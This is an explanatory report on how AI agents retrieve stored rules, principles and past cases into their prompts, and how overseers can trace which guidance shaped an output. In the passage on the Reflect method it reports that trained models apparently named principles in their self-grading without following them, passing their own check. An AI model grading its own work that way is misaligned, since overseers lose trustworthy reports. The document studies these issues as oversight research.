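# Retrieving stored guidance into an AI agent's prompt and finding out which guidance shaped its output

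## What is stored guidance, and why retrieve it at each turn?

Stored guidance is written text about how an AI system should behave, which the system's operator keeps outside the model in a file or database. It can include rules, principles, past judgments and lessons from earlier work. Before the model responds, software selects the pieces that seem relevant and copies them into the model's input, often making a new selection each time the model runs. Operators use this method for customer-service agents, coding assistants and other systems that have many instructions, only a few of which matter at any moment. When the selected instructions change from one run to the next, nobody can tell from an answer alone which of them shaped it.

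### The parts of an agent

A language model takes text as input and generates more text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it generates, and these normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account for one response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens as the largest size for the company's models. The system prompt takes up part of this window with standing instructions that the application supplies and users typically do not see.

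Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to look up an order. The host, the software around the model, runs the tool, appends the result (the tool output) to the conversation and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, describes the same loop and gives tool output its own message type, separate from user and developer messages.

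A turn is one model call, including its input and response. Vendors sometimes use the word to mean one customer message and one reply, but that exchange can take several model calls, each of which can include different guidance.

Between calls the model keeps nothing. A piece of text can affect a response only if the host puts it in the input or if training has already worked it into the weights. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) writes the first route as a formula:

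y_t ∼ f_θ( φ(o_t, s_t) ⊕ ψ(M_t; q_t) )

Here y_t is the output at step t, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The term φ(o_t, s_t) represents the agent's current observation and the rest of its state. M_t is the store, q_t is the system's query to it, ψ is the retrieval function, and ⊕ joins the two texts. Retrieval changes the model's input, shown inside the brackets, without changing θ.

Agents can retrieve stored facts in the same way, and researchers usually treat facts and guidance together as agent memory. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) comes close to separating them when it divides memory into knowledge and experience. A fact is a piece of information ("this customer lives in Lyon"), while guidance is an instruction ("ask for the order number"). The difference matters when tracing an output to its causes. If an agent mentions Lyon, the stored fact is the likely source. The stored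 instruction may be why it asks for an order number, but most support agents would ask for one anyway.

### A shop's support agent

Suppose that an online shop runs a support agent with a store of six guidance items, each a separate piece of text:

1. Ask for the order number before discussing a refund.
2. Never promise a refund date.
3. Do not commit to any repayment time.
4. Refunds above 200 euros go to a human.
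5. A past judgment: a customer whose parcel arrived damaged received a refund without having to return it.
6. Keep replies short when the customer is in a hurry.

The list has the kinds of flaws found in real ones. Items 2 and 3 are nearly the same rule, perhaps because two people wrote them in different months. Item 4 was correct at first, but it became stale guidance when the shop raised the limit to 500 euros. Item 5 records a decision but not which cases it applies to.

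Real stores hold very similar text. In *Fin Guidance best practices*, a manual for the commercial support agent Fin, Sher recommends an item that tells the agent to ask for the purchase date when a customer raises a refund without giving one. Another item sends any mention of a "billing error" to a human at once. Sher also warns against contradictory items, such as one that lets the agent offer a 15% credit for a billing error and another that forbids credits and requires the agent to escalate.

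### From writing an item to revising it

The cycle begins with writing an item. Often a member of staff does this, but a model can also draft the item from the record of earlier work. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides this drafting into three roles. A Generator attempts tasks, a Reflector draws lessons from the attempts, and a Curator turns the lessons into short entries, which ordinary code then merges into the existing collection. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the Generator marked it helpful and how often harmful. Items can range from a one-line rule to a whole worked case.

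Next, the system selects which items go into the input at this turn. Say a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, that she wants her money back and would like to know when, and that she is about to board a train. A good selection includes items 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 but leaves out item 4, because nobody has mentioned an amount yet. Once she supplies the order number, the agent looks up the order and the tool output shows a price of 240 euros, so item 4 now appears to apply. The main reason to select at every turn instead of once at the start is that what the agent learns along the way changes which guidance is relevant.

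Fin, made by the software company Intercom, works this way. According to its documentation, a workspace can hold up to 1,000 items and the agent chooses among them on each turn, so even a live, correctly configured rule may not be used in a given reply. Another design lets the agent decide when to search the store with a tool, but it may never do so. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports a run in which a coding agent made no memory calls in 114 turns, although it had four relevant notes in its store, a working connection to them and written encouragement to use them. That is a single control run, but it gives operators a reason to have the host insert guidance without waiting for the agent to ask.

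The host then inserts the selected text into the model's input, in the system prompt or elsewhere in the conversation. An item counts as delivered in a particular call when its text appears in that call's input. After that, the agent replies to the customer or calls a tool.

The host should also keep a retrieval log of which items it delivered in each task and whether the task succeeded. Fin's operators can see how often the agent applied an item and what share of those conversations it resolved or passed to staff.

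Clearing removes guidance from the prompt once the turn or task that needed it is over. Without it, the shop's agent might still be writing short replies an hour later, when the customer is home from her train and wants a full explanation. Designers have given this step less thought than the earlier ones. *REM* (2026), a system for storing, recalling and forgetting a coding agent's experience, notes that methods for deciding whether to retrieve are well developed, but methods for handling retrieved text inside a long-running loop are not.

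The last step is revision, in which a person or program uses the record to correct, merge or retire items. Fin keeps a version history and lets staff restore an earlier wording. A system can also retire an item without deleting it. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) separate what a system stores from what it uses. The system can keep an outdated entry in the archive and use it to answer questions about the past, but not questions about the present. For example, the shop's old 200-euro limit explains why a refund went to a human last spring, but it should not affect today's reply.

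### One fixed prompt, or training, instead

With six items, the shop does not need retrieval. It could put all of them in the system prompt, where they would be included in every call and a manager could read them in half a minute. IBM similarly advises, in the documentation for its Orchestrate agents, that behaviour that does not depend on what someone has just said should be defined in the fixed instructions.

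Retrieval becomes more useful as the store grows. Fin's limits of 1,000 items and 2,500 characters per item allow 2.5 million characters, or roughly 600,000 tokens of English text. The largest context windows can now hold that much, so cost is a better reason to select items than lack of space. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) estimates that the policy text in commercial prompts runs from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and uses 20 to 250 times as many input tokens as the user's question. Providers charge less for text they have cached from an earlier call, but according to Anthropic, cached text still takes up room in the window. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) calculated costs, including caching, for conversation histories, which hosts also resend at each turn. At 100,000 tokens, a store that supplies only selected facts became cheaper than the full history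 after about ten turns, but it recalled facts less accurately on most of the tests.

Long prompts can hurt accuracy too. Anthropic reports that a model's recall of what is in its context declines as the number of tokens rises, and advises developers against including every edge case they can think of in a prompt. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related result from artificial policy documents of graded difficulty, each placed whole in the prompt. The open model Qwen-3-32B completed 83% of tasks under a policy with three task types and simple conditions, but 11% under a policy with twelve task types and conditions nested three deep. Retrieval would help with only part of that drop, because it can leave out the eleven task types that do not apply but does not simplify the nested conditions of the one that does.

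Selecting guidance at each turn can require extra model calls. IBM's agents make a separate call to match guidance before each reasoning call, so a conversation with five user messages and three tool calls takes 16 model calls instead of 8. For a short list of rules, the extra calls aren't worthwhile. Selection can also fail to retrieve the right item, which can't happen when a fixed prompt includes all the guidance.

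The other alternative is to train the rules into the weights. Liu and colleagues did this with up to 30,000 worked examples, then gave the model a short policy identifier instead of the full document, which shortened prompts by up to 97.3%. Whether this worked better than the full prompt depended on the model. On a test with five task types and conditions three levels deep, the weaker Qwen-2.5-32B scored 1% with the full policy in its prompt and 85% after training, while Qwen-3-32B scored 53% with the policy and 47% after training.

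A model trained on a set of rules does badly when the rules change. When Liu and colleagues replaced the policy that Qwen-3-32B had learned with a new one, the trained model succeeded on 5 to 8% of tasks, against 53% for the untrained model with the policy in its prompt. A shop that had trained its 200-euro limit into a model would therefore have to retrain it to raise the limit to 500, whereas a shop that retrieves stored guidance can edit one line and the agent can use it on the next turn. Some operators train the model and also keep the rules in the prompt. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial content-moderation model that was trained on its policy, but whose deployed prompt was only 13% shorter than before and still contained every rule in detail. Even that reduction lowered performance at the strictest operating point from 71.3 to 66.9.

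OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the same tradeoff for content classifiers. A model that receives the policy at run time lets developers revise the policy quickly and review the reasoning behind each decision. But it is slower and needs more computing power than a conventional classifier, which learns from labelled examples and never receives the policy. A conventional classifier can also be more accurate if it has tens of thousands of good examples, but developers must retrain it when the policy changes.

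An overseer, someone whose job is to check the agent's conduct, can inspect a fixed prompt most easily because it is one document that applies to every reply. Retrieved guidance is just as readable, but the overseer also needs the retrieval log to know which parts of the store were used for a given reply. Rules in the weights can't be read as text. The overseer can read the document that the developer trained towards, but the model may not match it. OpenAI stated in its October 2025 Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the rules there. The simplest way to test an item's effect is to delete it and run the model again, which is possible only when the item is text in the prompt.

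### Delivered, used, influential, valuable

An overseer who asks whether an item "worked" may have any of four questions in mind. For item 2, and a reply to the customer with the broken lamp, they are:

- Delivery: was the sentence "Never promise a refund date" in the input of the call that produced the reply?
- Use: do the agent's recorded actions give evidence that it acted on the item, for example by citing the rule when it declined to name a date?
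- Influence: would the agent have named a date if the host had left the item out?
- Value: over many refund conversations, does the shop's agent succeed more often with the item than without it?

Putting guidance in an agent's prompt doesn't mean the agent will use it. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent with three memory systems. Depending on the system, the agent left 51 to 80% of the relevant entries unused, meaning it didn't act on them, open them further or mention them. Those entries held programming experience, so the share could be quite different for a shop's rules. Use of item 2 is also harder to detect because it is a prohibition, and a reply without a date looks the same whether the agent followed the rule or the subject never came up.

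Evidence that the agent used an item doesn't prove that the item influenced the reply, either. The agent may cite item 2 when caution learned in training would have kept it quiet about dates anyway. Deleting item 2 may not settle the question, because the nearly identical item 3 remains in the prompt. The reply may well stay the same even though the agent was following the rule. Xu and colleagues therefore present their verdicts as descriptions of what happened in a run, not as estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

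An item that influenced one output isn't necessarily valuable, because its value is an average over many outputs. Item 2 might prevent a rash promise to this customer but frustrate ten others who were entitled to a firm date. The outcome of a single task also doesn't show whether an item helped. Xu and colleagues found that the agent had used an entry to good effect in 383 runs, 89 of which still failed, and that an entry had misled it in 16 runs, 5 of which still succeeded.

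## In what form is guidance stored: rules, principles or past judgments?

The shop's six items come in more than one form. Item 1 is a rule that pairs a condition (the customer wants a refund) with an action (ask for the order number), while item 5 is a past judgment about one customer. The shop could also add a general principle, such as "treat customers fairly", or a list of lessons the agent has drawn from its own mistakes. An item's form affects how easily software can select it, how much the model has to interpret it, and whether an overseer can trace a reply back to it.

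### Condition-and-action rules

Rules with a clear condition and action are the easiest items to check. Under item 4, the agent must hand any refund above 200 euros to a human. Software can look for that condition in the conversation, and an overseer can check the record to see whether the agent handed the customer over.

Rules can also come from an agent's failures. In the prompts for Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to total a user's payments to roommates. It searched the payment descriptions for words such as "rent" and got 79 instead of 1,068. The resulting lesson has a condition (the task depends on someone's relationship to the user), an action (use the phone's contacts) and a warning against guessing from payment descriptions. A store could instead keep a description of the mistake and leave the model to infer the instruction.

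But a rule covers only the cases its author thought of, and even a precise rule needs interpretation. If the lamp cost 190 euros and the customer also wants 15 euros of postage back, item 4 doesn't specify whether the postage counts towards the 200-euro threshold.

### General principles

A principle covers more situations by being less specific about each of them. "Treat customers fairly" applies to the postage question and to thousands of others, but two managers could disagree about what it requires. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmful content better than one trained on human ratings. But more specific principles gave the researchers finer control over particular behaviours. A principle this broad also takes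 its meaning from whatever the training data contained, so developers can't easily predict how the model will apply it.

A list of principles is usually short enough for the host to include all of it in every prompt, which removes the problem of selection. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, do this and then have the model check its draft against the list. With M for the model, C for the list of principles and x for the user's message, the procedure is:

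1. Draft: y₀ = M(C, x)
2. Score: s = M(C, x, y₀), where s contains a score from 1 to 5 for each principle
3. Revise: if the lowest score is below 3, y = M(C, x, y₀, s); otherwise y = y₀

In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect his family. The model gives its draft a 4 for staying within the limits of an AI assistant's role but a 2 for considering different cultural perspectives. It then writes a critique of the draft and a revised answer that mentions how attitudes to guns differ.

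Bell and colleagues tested three models on two sets of 500 prompts, using one list of twelve principles and another of ten. They chose principles that the models' training had not emphasised, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. A larger model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the responses violated the principles. With all twelve principles in its prompt, Claude Haiku 3.5 still violated each one in 47.3% of its responses on average, so including principles in a prompt does not ensure that a model follows them. The check and revision cut this rate to 13.3%. GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell from 7.7% to 3.5% on the same list and from 10.4% to 2.0% on the other. Mistral 7B improved least, from 4.0% to 2.9%. The judge agreed with human raters 81% of the time on one list and 89% on the other, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another.

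The check increased the average response from 742 to 3,717 tokens for GPT-4.1 mini with twelve principles. An adaptation of an older self-correction method reduced violations further, to 1.8%, but used 7,277 tokens for a single round. The shop would probably not use this many tokens to answer every "where is my parcel?", but it might for replies that commit it to spending money.

The scores themselves are useful to an overseer. Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that written principles open a system's general constraints to public scrutiny but do little to explain any single decision. For each reply, Reflect records which principles the model marked as broken in its draft, along with the text before and after revision. That record can be wrong because the model grades its own work. Bell and colleagues trained models on Reflect's outputs and found that these models could do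 worse when put through the procedure again. They suspect that the models' drafts named principles without following them, and so passed the models' own check.

### Decided cases

Checking a draft against a vague principle doesn't make the principle any less vague. Caputo draws on lawyers' answers to this problem. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued that general words have an "open texture", meaning that they apply clearly to central examples but doubtfully to borderline ones. When a judge decides a doubtful case, the decision settles a little more of what the rule means, and later judges can build on it. Caputo applies this to AI. A model that has only the word "fair" must rely on its own understanding of it, but adding past decisions that people accepted as fair gives the model something more definite to extend.

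Cases also let people agree on guidance when they don't agree on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Two of the shop's managers might have approved the refund in item 5, one to keep the customer's goodwill and the other because return postage would have cost more than the goods. They could store the decision without agreeing on the reason.

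*Case Law Grounding*, a method that dates from 2023, turned this idea into a procedure for a language model. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, use it to decide, for instance, whether to keep or remove a comment in an online community:

1. Software converts the new comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then finds the 15 past comments with the closest embeddings.
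2. The model receives the new comment with one past comment and the moderator's decision on it, and marks the past comment relevant or not relevant. It does this separately for each of the 15.
3. Software takes the most common decision among the comments marked relevant. If there is a tie, the closest of the tied comments decides it.

The model therefore never gives a verdict of its own. It only chooses which precedents count.

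Chen and Zhang tested the method on comments from three Reddit communities, where it had to reproduce the moderators' decisions, and on social media posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. For comparison, a model received written guidelines and decided directly. Human volunteers also did both versions of the task. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using cases instead of guidelines.

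| Whose decisions the method had to match | Gain with a language model | Gain with human volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games moderators | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| r/Coronavirus moderators | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| r/AmItheAsshole moderators | 10.6 (not significant) | 3.3 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been the target | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been the target | 20.8 | 19.1 |

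These gains are large, but the volunteers judged only ten comments from r/Coronavirus and twenty from r/Games. The comparison also favoured cases. The two groups of toxicity raters rated posts differently but had the same written guidelines, whereas the past cases included each group's own ratings. Some of the gain may therefore come from information that the guidelines lacked, and better guidelines might have closed part of the gap.

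After the volunteers had marked the relevant cases, Chen and Zhang also asked them for their own decisions, which could differ from the precedents. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, they did better by 20 points. This result matters more for agents because an agent that finds past judgments in its prompt, much like the volunteers, can read them and still decide otherwise. The gains in the table apply only when precedents determine the outcome. Chen and Zhang did not test free decisions with a model because they could not fit all the cases into one prompt, though current context windows would hold them easily.

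That version has an advantage for attribution. The decision is a count of votes, and the model judges each case in a separate call, so an overseer can take out one case and recount without running the model again. Chen and Zhang used the same property to simulate smaller searches. With only one or three cases, accuracy became unpredictable, and it levelled off at somewhere between three and ten or more, depending on the group. (Deleting a case from the store itself takes slightly more work, because the sixteenth-closest case then moves into the set.)

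### Similar cases and relevant cases

The main objection to reasoning from cases is that a similar case may not be a relevant one. Sunstein himself grants that any two things have countless similarities and differences. Someone has to say which similarities matter, because the cases alone don't determine that. Hart illustrated this with a father who takes off his hat on entering a church to show his son how to behave. The son can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy.

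The shop would soon run into this problem. A search for cases like the broken lamp would find item 5, but it might also find a complaint from a customer who dropped a lamp at home, because the two complaints use nearly the same words. The important difference is who caused the damage. Price might matter too. A manager who approved item 5 to save on postage would want a 240-euro lamp back, but one who approved it for goodwill might not. Item 5 includes neither the price nor the reason, so the agent can't tell whether the case applies. Adding a sentence that gives the reason would help more than adding another case.

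In principle, the second step of Case Law Grounding deals with this. Chen and Zhang define a precedent as inapplicable if it differs from the new case in a critical way. But their instructions to the model leave that out and call a past decision relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the past one. So the model was filtering for similarity in a list that software had already selected for similarity. The method did well anyway, perhaps because most disputes in these communities are repetitive. A store of refund decisions, where one fact can reverse the outcome, would be a harder test.

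Sunstein replies that broad principles are no safer, because a judge can use one to justify almost anything. He cites *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which US Supreme Court Justice Holmes argued from the public welfare that states could sterilise people against their will. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that examples make no sense without the value behind them. For example, some people take off a head covering to pray and others put one on, and only the idea of piety explains why both count as the same practice. Sunstein later accepted that reasoning from cases needs some theory of what matters.

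Caputo concludes that principles and cases need each other, and proposes having members of the public decide concrete cases to give an AI's written principles a more definite meaning. Caputo offers no experiment to support the proposal, and has since begun working with the researchers who developed the case-based approach. Still, the argument holds for a store of any size, because the model can use the principle to identify which features of a case matter, and the case to see what the principle requires in practice.

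### Principles and cases together

Databricks' *MemAlign*, a commercial system for AI judges (models that grade the output of other models), stores both principles and past examples. In one of Databricks' examples, a support bot correctly explains to a customer why two charges have appeared and when one of them will be reversed. The AI judge approves the reply, but a human expert rejects it as too cold. When the expert explains why, MemAlign extracts a general principle from the explanation and adds it to a list. It also keeps individual examples, particularly those that the judge got wrong. For each new judgment, the prompt includes every principle and the most similar past examples (five in the tests).

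Databricks compared MemAlign with prompt optimisers, programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the versions that score best on labelled examples. On average over ten datasets, MemAlign took about 40 seconds and $0.03 to learn from up to 50 examples, while the optimisers took 9 to 85 minutes and $1 to $5. On examples it had already learned from, MemAlign often exceeded 90% accuracy, while the optimisers tended to level off in the 70s and 80s. MemAlign's search can return the very example being judged, along with the expert's verdict, which makes this result less impressive. On new examples, MemAlign did better at judging whether answers were correct and roughly tied in the other four categories.

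These figures come from the vendor, Databricks, which ran at least one of the rival programs, GEPA, on a light budget. They are stronger evidence about speed and cost than about better judgment. Searching for examples also adds 0.8 to 1 second to each judgment. Databricks tested removing either the principles or the examples on a single dataset about interpreting technical terms, and performance fell in both cases.

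This design puts every principle in every prompt, so the retrieval log lists the same principles whether a judgment was good or bad, and only the examples vary.

### Itemised lessons

Zhang and colleagues call ACE's list of lessons a playbook. They wanted to avoid two problems they saw in earlier methods. One is that automatic prompt writing tends to produce short, general instructions and lose the details. For example, an optimiser for software tests kept producing near-identical advice to create tests that check whether methods behave as expected, which is of little use to a programmer's agent.

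The other problem, which they call context collapse, arises when a model rewrites all its notes at every step. They observed it in an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out everyday jobs in simulated apps. At step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 the agent scored without notes.

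ACE makes small edits instead of rewriting the whole playbook. The Curator, the role that writes the entries, proposes only entries missing from the playbook. Code then merges entries whose embeddings are very close, which is probably true of the shop's items 2 and 3. Everything else stays word for word the same. The collapse above is a single episode, but a direct comparison also supports small edits. On AppWorld's standard tasks, ACE averaged 70.3 with small edits and 56.9 without them, while the agent alone averaged 53.3.

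Stable entries also make attribution easier. If the log shows entry 17 in the prompt on both Monday and Friday, an overseer can compare the two replies knowing that the entry's wording was the same, unless a merge changed it in between. A full rewrite may remove entry 17, which would rule out this comparison.

Zhang and colleagues report average gains over rival methods of 10.6 points on agent tasks and 8.6 points on financial ones. Adding a playbook to the same agent produced a larger gain on AppWorld, from 42.4 to 59.4. Accuracy on a medical diagnosis test rose from 75.2 to 90.2. The whole playbook went into the prompt in these tests, so they provide little evidence about selecting a few entries at each turn. The long prompt more than doubled the number of input tokens on AppWorld, although in a separate trial the provider could serve 91.8% of input tokens from its cache. The researchers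 also acknowledge that some tasks need only a short instruction or a single rule.

The helpful and harmful marks on each entry come from the model itself. In the finance tests, the Generator lists the identifiers of the entries it selects as relevant, and the Reflector then tags each one as helpful, harmful or neutral. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for all three roles in their main experiments. Nobody reruns the task without the entry, so each mark records the model's assessment, and a high count may not mean that an entry is worth keeping.

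That opinion is better informed when the Reflector has seen the correct answer, or the result of running the agent's code, before it assigns the tags. ACE can still help when some of the analysis is bad. On FiNER, a test of labelling figures in financial reports, the model scored 70.7 alone and 78.3 with ACE. The score was still 76.1 when the researchers had the Reflector give deliberately harmful advice at every fifth step, but it fell to 66.7 when the advice was harmful at every step. Honest analysis based on too little information did nearly as much damage, with a score of 67.3 when ACE had to learn during the test itself without seeing the correct answers.

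## How does a system choose what applies now?

Selecting guidance can be worthwhile even when the whole store would fit in the prompt, because models follow long lists of rules less reliably than short ones. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. A program could check every rule, such as the word count, the exact closing sentence or words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all its rules in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. With 80 rules, each of the other four models followed them all in at most 2% of essays. Real instruction files can be about as long as the 40-rule lists. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied 1,867 software repositories and found a median of 39 instructions in the files that coding agents load.

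Part of the fall happens because an essay fails if it breaks even one rule, and more rules mean more chances to fail. If each rule succeeds or fails independently, a score of 94% with 10 rules means that Sonnet 5 followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate it would have got 77% of the 40-rule essays entirely right. It actually got 24% right, which works out at about 96.5% per rule, so it got worse at following each rule but still followed nearly all of them.

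Models score much higher on a simpler test. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing a list of keywords, and the best included 68% of 500 keywords. The software vendor Arize repeated the test about a year later and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) that newer models included all 500, and GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000. These scores count each keyword separately, so they aren't comparable with Eliav's. A keyword is also an easy instruction because it always applies, whereas to follow the shop's item 4, the agent must first notice that a refund is above 200 euros.

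Conditions like that one make rules harder to follow. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compared different wordings of the same policies. Running on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code followed direct instructions 78% of the time and conditional ones 64% of the time. Selection may therefore also help by removing the condition. Once software has established that the customer wants a refund, the prompt can tell the agent to ask for the order number.

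### Searching by similarity

The usual cheap method is embedding search, which Case Law Grounding used to find similar comments. Software computes an embedding for each item when someone saves it and for each message when a customer writes, then compares the two. An embedding is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the standard comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

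Here q is the message's vector, d is an item's vector, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. To get q · d, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. The formula gives 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose vectors had only three numbers, and the vectors were (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the message about the broken lamp, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for item 1 and (0, 0.28, 0.96) for item 6. Each has a length of 1, so the score is just the top half of the formula. Item 1 scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while item 6 scores 0.17. The search would find item 1, the rule about order numbers, and miss item 6, the rule about customers in a hurry, even though this customer is about to board a train.

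The system also needs a cut-off. With a threshold, it takes every item that scores above a set value, such as 0.5, which could be none or forty. With top k, it takes the k highest-scoring items, however low they score. If k is 3, the system retrieves three rules even when a customer writes "thanks, goodbye". The retrieval log then fills up with items irrelevant to the task, which makes it harder to judge later how useful an item is. Duplicates also take up places, so items 2 and 3 could fill two of the three with what is really one rule.

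Many systems combine embedding search with keyword search, which catches exact terms such as product codes. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) ranks the items by each method and gives an item 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. An item ranked third on both lists gets 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 points, slightly more than the 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307 points for an item ranked first on one list and tenth on the other.

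Neither search can determine whether a rule's condition is true. *Guideline Matching*, from the documentation for Parlant, a framework for building customer-facing agents, gives the example of a rule that tells the agent not to offer the same payment method again when "the customer's card was already declined". Embedding search can detect that a conversation is about declined cards, but it can't reliably distinguish a customer whose card was declined from one who is only asking what would happen if it were. Numbers cause a similar problem. A message about a 190-euro refund has nearly the same wording as one about a 240-euro refund, but only the second meets the condition of item 4.

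### Asking a model which rules apply

A language model can judge conditions that similarity can't, but it is slower and costs more. Parlant keeps the cost down by giving the model only part of the store:

1. Prune: embedding search predicts which journeys are relevant. A journey is a multi-step procedure, such as returning a product. The software drops the items that belong only to other journeys, which typically leaves 10 to 30% of the total.
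2. Categorise: the software sorts the remaining items by the kind of reasoning they need. For example, a new rule needs a different check from one that the agent has already applied.
3. Batch: it groups items of the same category and sends the groups to a model in parallel.
4. Score: the model gives each item a score from 0 to 10 for whether it applies, along with a reason.
5. Resolve: the software applies any priorities or exclusions that staff have set between the matching items.

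The categories matter most for rules that could apply more than once. Suppose the shop's agent has asked for the order number and the customer has replied with a question about postage. Item 1's condition still holds, but it isn't clear whether the agent should ask again. For rules like this, Parlant's prompt makes the model record in a short form whether the condition has been met again and whether the action is still outstanding, and then decide whether to reapply the rule.

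Parlant's documentation describes batching as a compromise between making a separate call for each of 100 items, which would take too long, and covering them all in a single call, which would be less accurate. Pruning relies on similarity, so it can drop a journey that the customer is about to start, and then no model evaluates that journey's rules. The documentation gives no figures for how often this happens or how accurate the method is as a whole.

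The recorded reasons are useful to an overseer, particularly when the model rejects an item. They might show that the model interpreted the customer's request as an exchange, whereas embedding scores would show only that item 4 ranked seventh. The recorded reason may not be the true cause of the score, but staff can check it against the conversation.

IBM's Orchestrate agents use a simpler process with two phases. In the first, a model call receives the last 20 messages and the conditions of all the items, and picks the items that apply. In the second, the agent receives the chosen items along with everything else it needs to act. The host repeats both phases for every user message and every tool result, so this design doubles the number of model calls.

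The selecting call's weakness is that it doesn't receive the agent's instructions, tool definitions or context variables (stored values such as a customer's membership tier). If the shop wrote a rule for premium customers and kept their status in a variable, the call would have to guess who was premium. IBM warns that such guesses also take longer, because the model works through several possibilities before it answers. IBM advises writing only conditions that someone could check by reading the conversation.

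Nothing reconciles the two phases when their results conflict. In IBM's example, a user writes "I need this done ASAP", and the first call selects the guidance for urgent requests. The agent, with the full context, can tell that this is a routine request for documentation. But the urgent guidance is already in its prompt, with wording that places it above the agent's ordinary instructions. An overseer who reads only the reply might conclude that the agent misjudged the request, when in fact the first call did. To show which call made the mistake, the log has to include what the first call received and returned.

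### Letting the agent look for guidance

Some designs leave the choice to the agent because it has the most information. *PolicyBank* (2026) gives the agent a tool called "retrieve_policy", which returns guidelines relevant to the user's request. Other systems keep guidance in files and put only the file names and short descriptions in the prompt, so that the agent can choose which files to open.

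A large share of a store can end up in files like these. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) tracks the rules for coding agents in a single project over 41 days. On day 14, the developer capped the length of the file the agent always loads. Rules then moved into skill files, which the agent opens on demand, and into files that cover particular directories. By the end, the always-loaded file held less than a tenth of the project's rules (1,435 of 15,122 words).

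An agent that chooses which guidance to read will look for a relevant rule only if it suspects that one exists. The coding agent described earlier had four relevant notes but made no memory calls in 114 turns. File names help only if they match the problem. A file called "refunds" is easy to find when a customer wants her money back, but the agent may not think to open one called "tone" because she mentioned a train.

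Agents that do search for rules still miss some. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 240 problems in areas such as tax, procurement and database administration. The agents could search the rule documents and case files and run code. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 62% at identifying which rules applied and how they depended on one another.

Better selection would have fixed only some of the wrong answers. When Yuan and colleagues supplied the correct rules, GPT-6.1-Sol scored only 60% on the final answers, compared with 55% when it had to find the rules itself. Without the supplied rules, its score fell from 43% to 27% in procurement but stayed at 86% in tax. An operator can run the same comparison by inserting the right items by hand for a sample of tasks. If the agent still fails, a better search won't help much.

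### A second model that can stay silent

An agent can also lose track of a rule it has already read. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested agents working under a long handbook and found that a common failure was letting the immediate request override a standing rule. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, Meta AI, 2026) addresses this by adding a second model, the memory agent, which follows the first agent's work and can remind it.

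The memory agent runs before each of the acting agent's steps. It receives the task description, the last eight messages and a memory bank, which holds requirements, facts about the environment and a record of what the agent has tried. It first updates the bank by saving or deleting entries. Then it either writes a short reminder or returns a marker for no intervention. The host adds the reminder to the acting agent's next call only. Most of the bank comes from the current task, so it isn't a permanent store of guidance, but the selection method would work for one.

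In one test case, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status, although a tool result had shown an ordinary membership. The acting agent paid compensation based on this claim when it worked without the memory agent. When the two worked together, the memory agent sent the acting agent a reminder to rely on verified records.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. Wu and colleagues then changed parts of the design and reran τ²-Bench. The table gives the percentage of tasks Sonnet 4.5 completed.

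| What the acting agent received | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | All 278 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 68.0 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 55.0 |
| A reminder or nothing | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 61.2 |
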